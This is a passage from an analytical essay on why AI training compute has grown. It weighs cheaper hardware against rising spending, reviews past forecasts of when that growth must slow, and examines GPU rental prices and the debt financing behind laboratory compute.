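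Starting from AlexNet makes little difference to the comparison. At $14, AlexNet was already expensive for its time, since Epoch AI's cost trend for all systems rises from two cents in mid-2009 to only about a dollar by late 2012. Even a budget a thousand times larger, $14,000, would have paid for a run 35,000 times smaller than Grok 4.

Starting in the 1980s instead of 2012 reverses the result. At a Sun-3's cost per operation, $490 million would have bought 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training the postal-code network on a Sun-3 would have cost roughly $240, which at Grok 4's cost per operation would have bought 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 80 times what $490 million would have bought at the Sun-3's. Computation became millions of times cheaper between the Sun-3 and AlexNet's graphics cards while spending per run stayed low, so holding hardware costs at their 1980s level removes far more of the growth in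 compute than holding them at their 2012 level.

Both thought experiments change one factor and assume that the other would have followed its actual path, which is unlikely. If AI developers had never spent more than a few dollars on a run, Nvidia would have had little reason to build tensor cores. If chips had stopped improving in 2012, investors might have refused to pay $490 million for a model the size of GPT-4, or they might have paid more to make up for the lack of progress.

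### How prices and spending affect each other

When computation gets cheaper, people buy more of it. Whether they also spend more in total depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly purchases respond to price. If the amount bought is proportional to price^−ε, where ε is the elasticity, then spending is proportional to price^(1−ε), so it rises as the price falls whenever ε is greater than 1. For example, if the price halves, spending rises by 50% when purchases triple but falls by 25% when they rise by only half.

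When a resource becomes cheaper or more efficient to use, total use of it can rise. Economists call this the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who described it for coal in the nineteenth century. Axios applied the idea to AI in April 2026, reporting that more efficient chips and software were cutting the cost of computation, but usage was growing so fast that total spending kept rising.

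Falling prices probably do increase spending on AI compute (the Jevons effect), but they can't explain most of the growth in spending. If they alone had caused training compute to grow 5-fold a year while price-performance grew 1.49-fold, the price elasticity of demand would have to be about 4. But before 2010, spending per run stayed flat or fell as prices dropped. That implies an elasticity of about 1 or less, so something besides price must have increased demand.

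Epoch AI's quarterly chip data support this more directly. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024, spending on AI chips rose about 7-fold, from $3.8 billion to $26.9 billion, while performance per dollar rose only about 6%. Buyers wanted more computation at nearly the same price, most likely because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shown what large models could do.

Spending also affects hardware progress. Revenue from AI products lets developers buy more chips, and chip companies can spend part of the proceeds on designing better ones. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia earns a relatively high margin on the chips that developers use. It is unclear how much this money speeds up progress. From the P100 to the GB300, performance per dollar grew 49% a year, compared with 39% a year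 for GPUs between 2006 and 2015, when AI was a much smaller market. Part of that difference comes from shorter number formats.

In the short run, higher demand makes computation more expensive. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of an hour of GPU time had risen by about 30% that year, and thought the most likely cause was how quickly Anthropic and OpenAI were buying capacity. Prices kept rising after that. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that rental prices had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 had become more expensive to rent.

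The cloud provider Nebius announced that it would raise the price of renting some Nvidia chips by 17 to 21% from October 1, its second increase in three months, according to CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*. Its rival CoreWeave was also signing contracts at higher prices.

These increases change the cost of a run without changing the hardware. For Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour. By mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), while the median advertised price was $3.53. At the transaction price, Grok 4's 246 million hours would cost about $670 million, 38% more than Epoch AI's estimate. In the identity for training compute, a 27% fall in FLOP per dollar would offset this higher spending,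 even though the chips would be just as fast.

Not every developer pays these rental prices. Nebius gives discounts to customers who reserve large clusters for months, and companies that own their chips don't pay rent. But for developers who rent, high demand can raise prices enough to temporarily cancel the gain from better chips. When that happens, dividing compute growth between prices and spending understates how much the hardware has improved.

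### What a profit-maximizing company would spend

An economic model can estimate how much of the growth in spending is a response to cheaper hardware. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, built one for a company that trains a language model and sells its output. The company chooses the number of parameters n, the amount of training data d, and the amount of text t to sell. It knows its price-performance E, in FLOP per dollar, and maximizes

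profit = t × (ω f(q) − δt) − (6nd + 2nt) / E

The first part is revenue. The price customers will pay rises with the quality of the model, q, and falls as the company sells more text. ω and δ set the strength of these effects. The second part is the cost of computation, which takes 6nd operations for training and 2nt for serving customers. Quality is the smaller of a × n^α and b × d^β, so a larger model is no better without more data. Here a and b represent the efficiency of the training methods, and Hao and Merrill set both α and β to about 0.3.

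The function f determines how much customers value better models, and its shape depends on a number γ. At γ = −1, a model's value rises in proportion to its quality. At γ = 0, its value rises with the logarithm of quality, so each further improvement adds less value than the last.

When the company has enough data, cheaper hardware makes larger models profitable. Hao and Merrill show that optimal training spending grows no faster than price-performance, E, at γ = 0, and no faster than E^1.86 at γ = −1. At these limits, doubling price-performance would raise spending 2-fold or 3.6-fold, respectively. When data is scarce, the optimal model size depends on the data available, so doubling price-performance halves spending and leaves training compute unchanged.

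To compare the model with actual trends, Hao and Merrill used growth rates from Epoch AI: 5-fold a year for training compute, 1.37-fold for price-performance and 3-fold for algorithmic efficiency. Under the model, spending can grow by at most 4.11-fold a year at γ = 0 and 7.59-fold at γ = −1 (their formula actually gives 8.6-fold). They concluded that the observed 5-fold growth is too fast to be profitable at γ = 0 but would be optimal at a γ of about −0.77.

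But the 5-fold rate measures operations, while the limits apply to spending in dollars. Dividing 5 by 1.37, the yearly growth in operations per dollar, gives spending growth of 3.65-fold a year, which is below the limit even at γ = 0. The limits are also loose, as Hao and Merrill suspected. At γ = −1, revenue grows roughly as n^0.6 and training cost as n² / E, so optimal spending is proportional to E^0.43 rather than E^1.86. At γ = 0, the optimum rises only with the logarithm of quality, so 3.65-fold growth would again be too fast.

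The two corrections, solving for large models and using the growth rate in dollars, nearly cancel. With both, γ has to be about −0.82 for current spending growth to be optimal, close to the published −0.77. Current growth is therefore profitable in this model only if customers value better models almost in proportion to their quality.

At γ = −0.82, doubling price-performance raises optimal spending by only about 25%. Cheaper hardware therefore contributes a factor of 1.11 to the 3.65-fold yearly growth in spending. Better methods contribute a factor of 3.3 by making each dollar of computation produce a more valuable model. At Hao and Merrill's rates, cheaper hardware directly accounts for 20% of the 5-fold growth in compute, or 26% including the extra spending it encourages.

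The estimate depends on the strong assumptions that the company has no competitors, pays nothing for data or experiments, and knows in advance what customers will pay. Competition might push developers to spend more than is optimal in the model, whatever happens to chip prices. If data is already the main constraint, cheaper hardware in the model lowers the cost of training compute without increasing the amount used.

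## How long each source of growth can last

AI budgets can't keep growing several times faster than the economy. Hardware price-performance can keep improving without larger budgets, but it improves more slowly than budgets have grown. Once spending levels off, growth in training compute should therefore fall toward the rate at which hardware gets cheaper. Most forecasts of a slowdown use this argument, and they differ mainly in their assumptions about the most anyone would pay for one model and how soon budgets will reach that amount.

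### Compute growth without growing budgets

Training compute for frontier language models is growing about 5-fold a year and chip price-performance about 1.49-fold, which implies that spending is growing about 3.36-fold. The table shows how compute growth would change if spending grew more slowly and chips kept improving at the same rate.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute | Time for a tenfold increase | Time for a thousandfold increase |
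|---|---|---|---|
| 3.36-fold (current) | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 1.7-fold (recent capital expenditure of the largest cloud companies) | 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 7.4 years |
| 1.03-fold (roughly the growth of the US economy) | 1.53-fold | 5.4 years | 16 years |
| None | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 17 years |

The exact limit on spending has little effect on how long rapid growth can last. If the cost of the largest run grew 3.36-fold a year from the $490 million spent on Grok 4 in 2025, it would reach one percent of US GDP, roughly $330 billion, around the end of 2030. Raising the limit a hundredfold, to all of US GDP, would add less than four years. Only much faster economic growth, perhaps caused by AI itself, would remove the limit.

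The slowdown would be gradual because, as Epoch AI points out, a company that spends the same amount on chips each year still adds to its total stock. Suppose the computing power a company buys has been growing 2.5-fold a year, and then its yearly spending stops rising. If it retires no chips, its total computing power still grows 1.9-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second, with yearly growth then falling towards 1.49-fold.

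### Carey and Garfinkel in 2018

Carey asked how soon OpenAI's trend, in which compute doubles every 3.5 months, would become unaffordable. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. He set the spending limit at $20 billion for private companies, which is close to the yearly research budgets of Amazon and Google. He set it at $200 billion for the US government, or 1% of GDP, a share comparable to the Manhattan Project's.

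With costs rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, companies could keep up with the trend for about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. New hardware that made computation another thousand times cheaper would add 3 to 4 years. Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had just told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing hardware technology.

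Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but it ended long before spending reached the limits he estimated. GPT-3 cost about $2 million to train in 2020, a ten-thousandth of his limit for companies, and even Grok 4 cost only a fortieth of that limit. He had said his figures were upper bounds and the trend might end sooner.

The $20 billion limit now looks too low, since OpenAI has committed to spending $50 billion on compute in 2026. Even so, if the cost of the largest training run grows 2.4-fold to 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's cost, it won't reach $20 billion until between mid-2028 and late 2029.

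Ben Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* (2018) drew a gloomier conclusion from the same data. If compute had been growing faster than people thought, each increase had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was harder to sustain. He expected progress to slow soon, while AI was still disappointing, unless circumstances changed greatly.

*On AI and Compute* (2019) objected that this assumes people can accurately judge how capable current systems are. If capability depends on both compute and algorithm quality, then higher compute than expected could mean that the algorithms are worse than people thought, or that the systems are more capable than they seemed. The post still estimated that the trend would last only about 2.5 more years.

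Garfinkel was right about the 3.5-month doubling, but the wider slowdown he expected did not happen. Circumstances did change greatly, as ChatGPT's success brought AI research far more money than it had ever had, and methods kept improving. His point about returns has held up better, since each further improvement still takes a multiple of the previous compute.

### A trend that had already broken

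Lohn and Musser's 2022 policy brief *AI and Compute*, which shares its title with OpenAI's analysis, extended the trend again, using a 3.4-month doubling time. At Google's cloud prices, the largest model at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million to train, and by June 2026 a single run would have cost more than US GDP. If computation per dollar doubled every four years, costs would pass GDP in November 2026 instead, and if it doubled every two years, in May 2027. Cheaper hardware made so little difference because costs on this trend rose more than elevenfold a year.

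Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. The trend had in fact already broken. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that their trendline projected for its release date, and when GPT-4 came out in March 2023, the projection was roughly 90 times the compute it used.

They were less successful in predicting what would replace the trend. They expected future progress to depend more on better methods and specialized applications than on large increases in compute. Instead, compute growth slowed to a doubling about every six months, still far faster than cheaper hardware alone could provide. Like Carey, they had shown only that one rate was unaffordable, and a slower rate could continue for years before reaching the same limits.

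The technical obstacles also proved less serious than Lohn and Musser feared. They called traffic between processors arguably the main impediment to larger models, when one of the largest systems used 4,480 GPUs. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 analysis on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 GPUs in 2022, and developers were using about 100,000 by 2024. Lohn and Musser also thought gains from shorter number formats were running out, but the major laboratories have since moved much of their training to 8-bit formats.

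Their estimate for GPT-4 was fairly good. They assumed it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 and calculated that training it would take at least 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about half that much compute, and the training run would have cost around $80 million at cloud prices.

### Cotra's assumptions and the superforecasters'

Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, on when brain-scale computation might become affordable, forecast spending and hardware prices separately. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares those forecasts with ones made in a 2022 tournament by superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. The last column shows what has happened since.

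| | Cotra | Median superforecaster | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 | $40 million for GPT-4, $490 million for Grok 4 in 2025 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, revised to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ for Grok 4 |
| Halving time for the price of computation | 2.5 years from 2025 | 4.1 years from 2024 | 1.7 years from 2023 to 2025 |
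| Doubling time for spending | 2.5 years from 2025 | 8.4 years from 2024 | not yet known |

Cotra's spending forecast was about twice the cost of the largest known run. She reasoned that technology companies already had the money, and enough enthusiasm, to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research that earned little at first. Her original price forecast was too pessimistic by a factor of about 2.5. She revised it to allow for better chips, the discounts large companies get and higher utilization, but the new forecast was too optimistic by nearly a factor of four.

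The superforecasters did much worse on spending. In the year they made their forecasts, OpenAI trained GPT-4 at a cost above their median forecast for 2024. Many had started from recent costs of around $10 million and applied a modest multiplier. One team cited Carey's calculation as evidence that spending could not keep rising, though his limits were thousands of times higher than the $10 million that runs then cost.

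Cotra assumed that a final training run would cost $100 billion in 2040. The largest technology companies each had $50 to $100 billion or more in cash and market values near $1 trillion, and she thought they might borrow 10% to 50% of their market value for a potentially transformative project. After 2040, she capped spending on a run at 1% of the largest country's GDP.

Her forecast therefore included a slowdown from 2025. To reach $100 billion by 2040, spending would have to double about every two years, and with her price trend, compute would grow only about 1.9-fold a year. Laboratories' total compute spending is growing much faster than that. But no known training run has exceeded Grok 4's, so it is too early to say she was wrong about the largest runs.

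Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, likewise finds that Cotra was close on spending and hardware prices. Her forecast was still badly off, mainly because she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year, while a later estimate put it at 200%.

### How much of the world's compute laboratories can take

A laboratory's compute can grow faster than the world's total as long as other companies have chips it can buy or rent. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute was growing about 4-fold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's total was growing about 3-fold.

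If the two laboratories start with 20% of the total and their compute keeps growing 4-fold a year while the total grows 3-fold, their share increases by a third each year. It doubles in about 2.5 years and reaches roughly 80% within five. A laboratory can increase its share without adding to the world's supply by renting compute from another company. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for the entire Colossus 1 data center, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2.

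Once the leading laboratories use most of the industry's compute, their own can grow only as fast as the total. If chips improve 1.49-fold a year, sustaining 4-fold annual growth in compute would require industry capital expenditure to grow 2.7-fold a year. That spending would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, more than half of current US GDP. Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

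The date is much less certain than the arithmetic because it relies on estimates of laboratory compute that Epoch AI calls tentative, and on a growth rate for OpenAI that comes from just three year-end figures. A single training run can also grow by taking a larger share of its laboratory's compute. If the largest runs use about 2.5% of the world's AI computing power, as Epoch AI estimated in 2025, a run could grow tenfold by using 25%. With runs growing 5-fold a year and the world total 3-fold, the share would take about four and a half years to rise that far. But the laboratory would have fewer chips for experiments and customers, and it could make this change only once.

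### Anthropic's borrowed billions

By borrowing, an AI laboratory can build far more than its current income would pay for. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI had identified almost $50 billion of debt connected with the project.

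The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. Investors led by funds managed by Apollo lend the money to a company created for the purpose, which buys the hardware in stages and leases it to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the debt, and the hardware is collateral. Broadcom, which benefits when customers install more TPUs, covers most of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic defaults.

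Five data centers for the same project account for another $15.2 billion. Developers borrow to build them and lease them to the cloud company Fluidstack, which supplies the capacity to Anthropic. Google partly protects the lenders in case Fluidstack stops paying rent.

Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion of the TPU debt, $24 billion, and 8.5% on the riskier $4.5 billion that Broadcom didn't guarantee. The guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the guaranteed lenders also get their money back first. Even without the guarantee, some investors lent billions based on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of the chips.

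Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute. That is convincing for projects of this size, but much larger ones would need far larger guarantees or more lenders willing to lend without them. Broadcom and the investors describe this deal as the first in a program to support more than 20 gigawatts through 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, the computing systems alone would cost up to about $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, it would be exposed to losses on roughly $600 billion.

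Debt also has to be repaid from revenue. If Anthropic's lease payments repaid the full $34.5 billion over five years at about 6% average interest, they would come to around $8 billion a year. That was nearly all of Anthropic's annualized revenue when it announced the project, but about a sixth of the $47 billion it had reached by May 2026. Similar deals can continue while revenue grows this fast, but if growth stalls, lenders will probably become cautious well before spending reaches any limit set by the size of the economy.

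### A slowdown after 2028

*Slowdown After 2028* applies the argument to whole clusters. It compares the cluster that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with one planned for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, and finds that peak speed grew about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. The hardware for a leading cluster cost $4 to $5 billion in 2024 and $22 to $28 billion in 2026, so the cost grew 2.35-fold a year. At that rate, a leading cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

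According to the analysis, the first sum is barely plausible and the second is out of reach unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If spending levels off after 2028, compute will grow only as fast as price-performance, at 1.4-fold a year. Clusters would have become about 2,000 times faster between 2022 and 2028, and repeating that gain would take 22 years, until about 2050, or 19 years at Epoch AI's newer rate of 1.49-fold a year.

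A $140 billion cluster looks less extreme now than it did in 2025, because AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year. The $770 billion cluster would still take most of the industry's investment for a year. These figures are purchase prices, and a single training run would use up only a small part of a cluster's value.

One commenter on the analysis proposed replacing dollars with the physical supply of chips:

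training compute = speed per unit of chip area × area produced × share used for the run × training time

He expected the first three factors to grow about 1.35-fold, 1.65-fold and 1.5-fold a year over the following three years, or roughly 3.3-fold a year together. The share used for one run can't rise forever. AI chips used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of them, so their production could grow quickly at first, but it would also slow once AI had taken up the spare capacity of existing factories. In the long run, he estimated that production would grow 1.3-fold a year and speed 1.2-fold, or 1.56-fold together.

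The analysis's author replied that more chips help a developer with a fixed budget only if chips also get cheaper, and that chip area probably won't get cheaper because advanced chips are getting harder to make. The two long-run estimates, 1.4-fold and 1.56-fold, are still close to each other compared with the current 5-fold growth, and both imply a severe slowdown once budgets stop growing.

Running out of text could make developers reluctant to pay for larger runs even earlier. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, a $140 billion cluster could perform a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which might need 1,400 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) to train one common type of model most efficiently. Developers could train on 100 trillion tokens 14 times, but repetition becomes less useful after about five passes. They might use video or reinforcement learning instead, though in 2025 there was little public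 evidence that reinforcement learning would keep improving models at that scale.

Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027, partly for this kind of reason. He thinks developers can increase compute for reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matches the compute used for the initial training on text, and perhaps tenfold again after that. Beyond that, increases become much more expensive. He expects scaling to keep mattering, but perhaps about half as much.

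Another commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress would not be obviously slower until around 2031 or 2032, because developers take time to learn to use larger clusters well. If so, continued progress in 2027 or 2028 would be weak evidence that compute growth can last.

### How long computation can keep getting cheaper

If spending levels off, growth in training compute will depend largely on how fast hardware gets cheaper, and forecasts of that rate differ widely. If the price of compute halves every 4.1 years, as the superforecasters predict, the compute a fixed budget can buy would take almost 14 years to grow tenfold. With Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years, it would take about 8 years, and at the recent rate of 1.49-fold growth per year, about 6.

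The superforecasters based their slower rate on physical limits to shrinking transistors, diminishing returns to research and a possible war over Taiwan. Their rate deserves little weight because many of them had used outdated prices, and some predicted future costs above what chips already cost at the time. Cotra also thought recent slow progress probably reflected diminishing returns in silicon, but she chose a faster rate because the older trend had continued through several changes of technology. She expected new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing, to eventually sustain it. She considered her hardware forecast especially unreliable after 2040.

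Several improvements don't depend on smaller transistors, but developers can make each one only once. The table compares them with the progress they would replace.

| Improvement | Gain in FLOP per dollar | Equivalent progress at 1.49-fold a year | Equivalent growth at 5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the length of numbers, for example from 8 bits to 4 | about 2-fold | 1.7 years | 5 months |
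| Cheaper movement of data within and between chips | about 3-fold | 2.8 years | 8 months |
| Lower profit margins for chip makers | 1.4-fold to 2.5-fold | 0.9 to 2.3 years | 3 to 7 months |

The second row is Cotra's estimate from 2020, when moving data accounted for about 70% to 80% of a GPU's cost. Developers may already have achieved some of this gain since then. The third row uses an estimate by a commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* that competition could lower the cost of Nvidia-based data centers by 30% to 60%. Google would gain less, since it already gets its own chips at close to manufacturing cost.

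Even if every improvement in the table were fully achieved, FLOP per dollar would rise only about 15-fold. Hardware would take almost seven years to improve that much at its recent rate, but training compute grows that much in 20 months at its current rate. These one-time gains could reduce the slowdown, but they couldn't replace growing budgets for long.

Adding these gains to the long-run trend may also count them twice. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that Moore's law itself was largely a series of one-time improvements, with new ones appearing as old ones ran out. The recent 1.49-fold rate also includes gains from chips designed for AI. Continuing at that rate may take a steady supply of new ideas, possibly including those in the table.

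Advanced packaging joins several pieces of silicon into one chip. This saves on the servers and connections that a larger number of separate chips would need, but it doesn't make the silicon itself cheaper. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than processors, limited AI chip production in 2025. More packaging and memory capacity could lower prices by easing the shortage.

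Prices would probably also fall if AI companies stopped increasing their budgets, because chip makers would have to compete harder for orders. Compute could then grow faster than the usual hardware rate for a year or two. But lower margins would leave chip makers with less money to develop new designs, which could slow hardware progress later.
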